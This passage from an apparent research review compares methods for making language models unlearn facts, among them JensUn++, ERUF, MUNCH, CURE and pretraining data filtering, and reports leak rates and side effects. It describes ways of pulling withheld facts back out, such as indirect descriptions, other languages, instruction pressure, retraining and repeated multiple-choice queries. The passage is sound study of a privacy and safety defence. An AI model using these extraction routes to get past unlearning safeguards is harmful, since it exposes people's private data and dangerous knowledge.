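The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reverse questions, because the two data sets also differ in the facts the model should keep, and the researchers tuned each method separately for each set. They also chose the settings using results on the Challenger test questions, which probably makes every method look better than it is. When they reused those settings to unlearn all four of SUITE's topics one after another, the model leaked 29% of the facts with NPO and 14% with JensUn. Part of that increase may come from the added difficulty of unlearning several topics in sequence.

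Unlearning takes a modest amount of computing time. One topic took about an hour and a half, though the search for good settings on the 3-billion-weight Llama took 96 hours. Writing the data may be harder. Each topic needed 425 to 450 questions about facts to keep, arranged by how closely they relate to the withheld ones. Language models can draft such a list for a space shuttle, but for a private person the developer may not know which related facts the model has learned.

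### Wording the facts before the model learns them

How a fact is presented in training also affects how easily it can be removed from a model. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned three models with 2 to 8 billion weights on facts about invented people. One version of the training text stated each fact only one way, and another used several paraphrases. They then used gradient ascent or task vectors, at a range of strengths, to remove some of the facts, and compared how fast the model lost those facts with how fast it lost the others.

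Facts learned in several wordings were easier to remove selectively, even when the test used wordings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning. Facts were harder to remove when the training text put them in the same passage as facts the model should keep. Biographies usually combine facts this way. For example, a paragraph about Stephen King's life may mention both his marriage and his novels.

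Skow and colleagues found that facts learned in several languages were hard to remove by unlearning in one, which looks like the opposite result. Both findings could hold if a model stores paraphrases largely together within one language but partly separately across languages. Neither study tested this.

The advice is practical for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records, because the company can write each fact separately and in several ways. It is little help with text from the web. Another drawback is that the model learns the facts better. After training on several wordings, Llama 2 7B gave the right completion of an unfamiliar wording an average probability of 0.68, compared with 0.47 after training on a single wording. Facts that nobody asks to remove would therefore be easier to elicit.

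### How JensUn++ works

JensUn++ trains a model to give a readable refusal to questions about the withheld facts and to answer everything else as it did before.

1. **Choose the refusal.** The developer asks the unaltered model about things nobody could know, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular day, and adapts its reply. For Llama, the result is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."
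2. **Practise breaking off.** In half of the training examples the refusal directly follows the question. In the rest, the first part of the true answer comes first, and the model has to switch to the refusal. Short openings are more common than long ones.
3. **Hold the other answers still.** For facts to keep, the training penalises any difference between the word probabilities of the new model and those of the original. The first token of the answer carries half the weight, because a wrong start usually spoils the rest.
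4. **Balance the two aims.** At each step, the method compares how strongly each aim is pushing on the model's output, and rescales the push to forget.
5. **Pair similar questions.** The question of how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart might go with the question of how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. The model then cannot rely on the form of the question to decide when to refuse.

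The balancing step multiplies the forgetting loss by

α = ‖g_r‖ / (‖g_f‖ + ε)

where g_r and g_f are the gradients of the retaining and forgetting losses with respect to the model's output scores, ‖·‖ is their size and ε is 0.00001. Early in training, the model still matches the original on facts to keep, so g_r is small and g_f is large. If g_f is 100 times larger, α is about 0.01, which stops the push to forget from overwhelming everything else. Later the imbalance reverses and α rises. The calculation adds almost no computing time.

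Training the model to break off mattered most. Without that practice, the model leaked 48% of the Challenger facts instead of none, even though it had learned its training examples almost perfectly. Removing the pairing did not weaken forgetting, but it lowered the score on facts the model was meant to keep, from 50.5% to 48.0%.

These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B after it had unlearned the four topics in turn. The closest facts are about the same entity but not the withheld topic, such as the year the Challenger shuttle first flew.

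| Method | Facts leaked | Gibberish answers | Facts to keep | Closest facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.4% | 53.2% | 44.0% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0% | 51.6% | 38.7% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77.2% | 50.0% | 25.3% |
| NPO | 29% | 25.3% | 43.3% | 24.0% |
| PDU | 33% | 79.6% | 51.8% | 30.7% |
| Gradient difference | 38% | 84.1% | 47.4% | 17.3% |

All three leaks from JensUn++ came from the last topic, Britney Spears's conservatorship. On Ministral 3B, JensUn++ leaked 3% and the older JensUn 4%, so the main improvement there was that the model refused in sentences instead of writing gibberish. When models unlearned all four topics at once, JensUn++ leaked between 0% and 10%, depending on the model.

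The models also forgot some facts they were meant to keep, which is hard to see in the overall score on those facts. On the facts closest to the ones they were meant to forget, Llama lost about an eighth of its correct answers and Ministral lost about a quarter, falling from 38.7% to 29.3% correct. If each of the three topics with such questions had 25 of them, these losses amount to four and seven questions, so their exact size is uncertain. Every other method in the table caused larger losses.

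Other results suggest that JensUn++ does not fully remove the facts. After further training on facts the model was meant to keep, leaks about the Challenger rose from zero to 16%. The standard refusal could also show an outsider which topics the developer has targeted. The researchers ran the largest model, Qwen3.5 9B, with its reasoning switched off, so they did not test whether the facts would appear in a reasoning trace.

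### Suppressing the internal signature of a person

ERUF aims at the model's representation of a person instead of a list of answers. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) first ask a model many questions about that person and about other people, and record its internal activity. They subtract the average activity for everyone else from the average for that person, and call the resulting direction the person's signature.

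They insert a small component into some of the layers. When the model's activity points unusually strongly along the signature, the component weakens only that part of the activity. They then train a small set of added weights to reproduce the suppressed behaviour, which makes the component unnecessary. This training also penalises the original factual answers and any probability the model gives to the person's name.

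EL10 is a measure for detecting hidden traces of information about the person. It adds up the probability of up to ten words associated with the person over the first ten steps of the model's answer, then divides that total by the same total for the unaltered model. On Llama 3.1 8B the result was 0.052, so about 5% of the original probability remained.

A low EL10 does not prove that the representation is gone. EL10 covers a few chosen words at the start of an answer, and pieces of the person's name fill the list when there are too few other words. The training penalises those name pieces, so EL10 partly measures whether the penalty worked. When Mahmood and colleagues left that penalty out, EL10 rose from 0.066 to 1.275. They describe EL10 as a proxy and do not claim irreversible deletion.

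Questions designed to recover the person give more useful evidence. On Llama 3.1 8B, they succeeded 63.9% of the time before ERUF and 20.2% after.

| Type of question | Before | After | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a profile | 77.1% | 12.9% | 17% |
| Clue about a relationship | 79.0% | 15.5% | 20% |
| Alias only | 88.9% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Description only | 69.7% | 21.3% | 30% |
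| Another language | 84.5% | 32.8% | 39% |
| Pressure to follow instructions | 69.7% | 34.1% | 49% |

Descriptions still recovered more than direct requests, as they did with other unlearning methods. The percentages also imply slightly different numbers of questions before and after unlearning. In a comparison that used the same 750 questions both times, for questions that left out the person's name, the share of answers containing one of the person's aliases fell from 31% to 7%.

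The method looked weaker on RWKU questions, which another team had written. For four musicians, the model's answers kept 76% of their original overlap with the right answers on fill-in-the-blank questions and 49% on ordinary ones. Some of the remaining overlap may come from guessing.

Results also varied between models. On Llama 3B and an 8B Qwen model, the person's name rarely or never appeared in the output, but EL10 rose above its original level, to 3 and 11. On a 3B DeepSeek model, the name still appeared in 46% of answers. ERUF changed most general test scores by less than a point but lowered two by about four points. It also sometimes suppressed other musicians the model was supposed to remember.

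### MUNCH: splitting the question

A developer can also leave an imperfectly unlearned model unchanged and build checks around it. MUNCH, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2024, breaks a multi-hop question into the direct questions that unlearning handles best.

Suppose someone asks who is married to the author of *The Shining*. GPT-4o splits this into "Who is the author of *The Shining*?" and "Who is that person's spouse?" The original model, from before the unlearning, answers each part in turn. The system then compares the parts with a stored list of withheld facts. If a part doesn't clearly match one, the system calculates how surprising the original model's answer is to the unlearned model:

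uncertainty = −log P(answer)

Here P is the probability that the unlearned model gives the answer. If the model gives "Tabitha King" a probability of 0.9, the uncertainty is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.001, the uncertainty is about 6.9. When the uncertainty for any part of the question exceeds a threshold, the system declines to answer the whole question.

The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B after it unlearned 523 facts. The scores are probing accuracy, the main measure in the team's earlier multi-hop tests.

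| Unlearning method, with training on the retain set | Withheld, alone | Withheld, with MUNCH | To keep, alone | To keep, with MUNCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 88.3% | 6.8% | 93.0% | 80.5% |
| DPO | 90.3% | 6.7% | 95.4% | 80.8% |
| NPO | 90.0% | 7.4% | 95.4% | 86.2% |

MUNCH stopped most multi-hop leaks but also lost the answers to between 9 and 15 in every 100 harmless questions. Unlearning fewer facts did not reduce this loss. With only 104 facts to forget, the NPO version lost the answers to 22 in 100. These false refusals probably occur because unlearning also makes the model less certain of many facts it should have kept, and MUNCH does not distinguish that uncertainty from uncertainty about the facts the model was meant to forget.

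For a two-hop question, MUNCH needs a call to GPT-4o, two answers from the original model and up to two checks by the unlearned one, so the developer has to keep both models running. MUNCH also depends on the first round of unlearning. If the unlearned model still assigns a high probability to a fact when asked directly, MUNCH will miss it unless the stored list catches it.

### CURE: correcting the answer

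CURE, described in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, checks the answer instead of the question. The unaltered model writes a draft, and the system retrieves the withheld facts that best match the question and the draft. A corrector, made up of 14 million added weights, then checks whether the draft reveals any of these facts and rewrites it if so. The user's phrasing matters less because a withheld fact can leak only if it appears in the draft.

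For the fictional authors, CURE cut leaks from 98.3% to 2.3% on direct questions and from 15.6% to 4.8% on indirect ones, where guessing alone gives 3.6%. By Skow and colleagues' formula, CURE left about 10% of the access that indirect questions gave, compared with 91% for RMU. Telling the model that it knew nothing about the withheld subject raised indirect leaks to 22.4%.

The model's scores on facts it was meant to keep were the same to four decimal places with and without CURE, which suggests that the corrector left almost every harmless answer unchanged. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the corrector had been trained on other fictional authors from the same data set. With CURE, answers took 1.32 times as long on average. The extra time should be lower in ordinary use, where fewer drafts need rewriting.

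Handling a new fact only requires adding it to the list. Over 20 successive requests, CURE's performance held steady, while NPO soon ruined the model and RMU gradually reduced its usefulness to about 75% of the original.

CURE's rewritten answers cause a different problem, because they can replace facts with inventions. In one example, CURE changed the occupation of an author's father from civil engineer to chef. This is harmless for a fictional author, but a real person who asks for privacy may not want the model to invent details about their family.

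Invented answers can also reveal the correct one. On multiple-choice questions about biology with weapons uses, the model with CURE was right 0.08% of the time, while guessing would score about 25%, so it must be avoiding the right option. Someone who asked the same question repeatedly could rule out each option it chose and be left with the answer, much as the missing number revealed the secret in experiments by Fairoze and colleagues.

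CURE and MUNCH both leave the withheld facts in the original model and also store them in a separate list. This is awkward when a person has asked a company to delete their data, because the company has to keep a record of what the model must not say. Neither system protects a model whose weights the developer releases, because users can run the model without the checks. A model that shows its reasoning would also need a check on that reasoning.

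### Leaving the data out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology with possible weapons uses out of the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best methods applied after training.

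The filter removed a lot of text to achieve this. The keyword version removed 8.4% of all pretraining documents and 9.4% in a later stage of training. In that later stage, adding a classifier to check the flagged documents kept almost half of them, which cut the share removed to 5.0%.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on the filter and the measure. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares how much further training it takes to restore medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as one unlearned with RMU, but a model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. Filtering's advantage over RMU also grew with model size.

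More recently, Glarou and Jaggi combined document filtering with suppressing the unwanted knowledge throughout pretraining. By their measure, this more than doubled resistance to relearning compared with either filtering alone or RMU, with limited damage to other abilities. Their largest model had a billion weights, and they too used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information from its prompt, including anything it finds by searching the web. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

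These studies mostly measure how hard it is to train the knowledge back in. They do not test whether a model reveals facts about a filtered person when a question uses a description or a chain of facts. The model could still guess some of the filtered facts, or deduce them from related text that the filter missed.

Timing is the larger obstacle for a person who asks for deletion. The overhead of less than 1% applies only when the developer knows what to leave out before training. If King asked for his marriage to be removed from a finished model, filtering would require repeating all of pretraining.

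The filter also has to find the relevant text. *Beyond Data Filtering* calls accurate labelling at scale a critical challenge and discusses an alternative. Training steers unwanted knowledge into particular weights, which the developer can later delete. Knowledge from unlabelled text on the same subject tends to end up in those weights too, and one method still worked when the labels covered only half of the harmful examples. This approach would be better suited to removing knowledge of a field such as virology than knowledge of one marriage, because the developer would have to set aside weights for each person before knowing who would ask to be forgotten.
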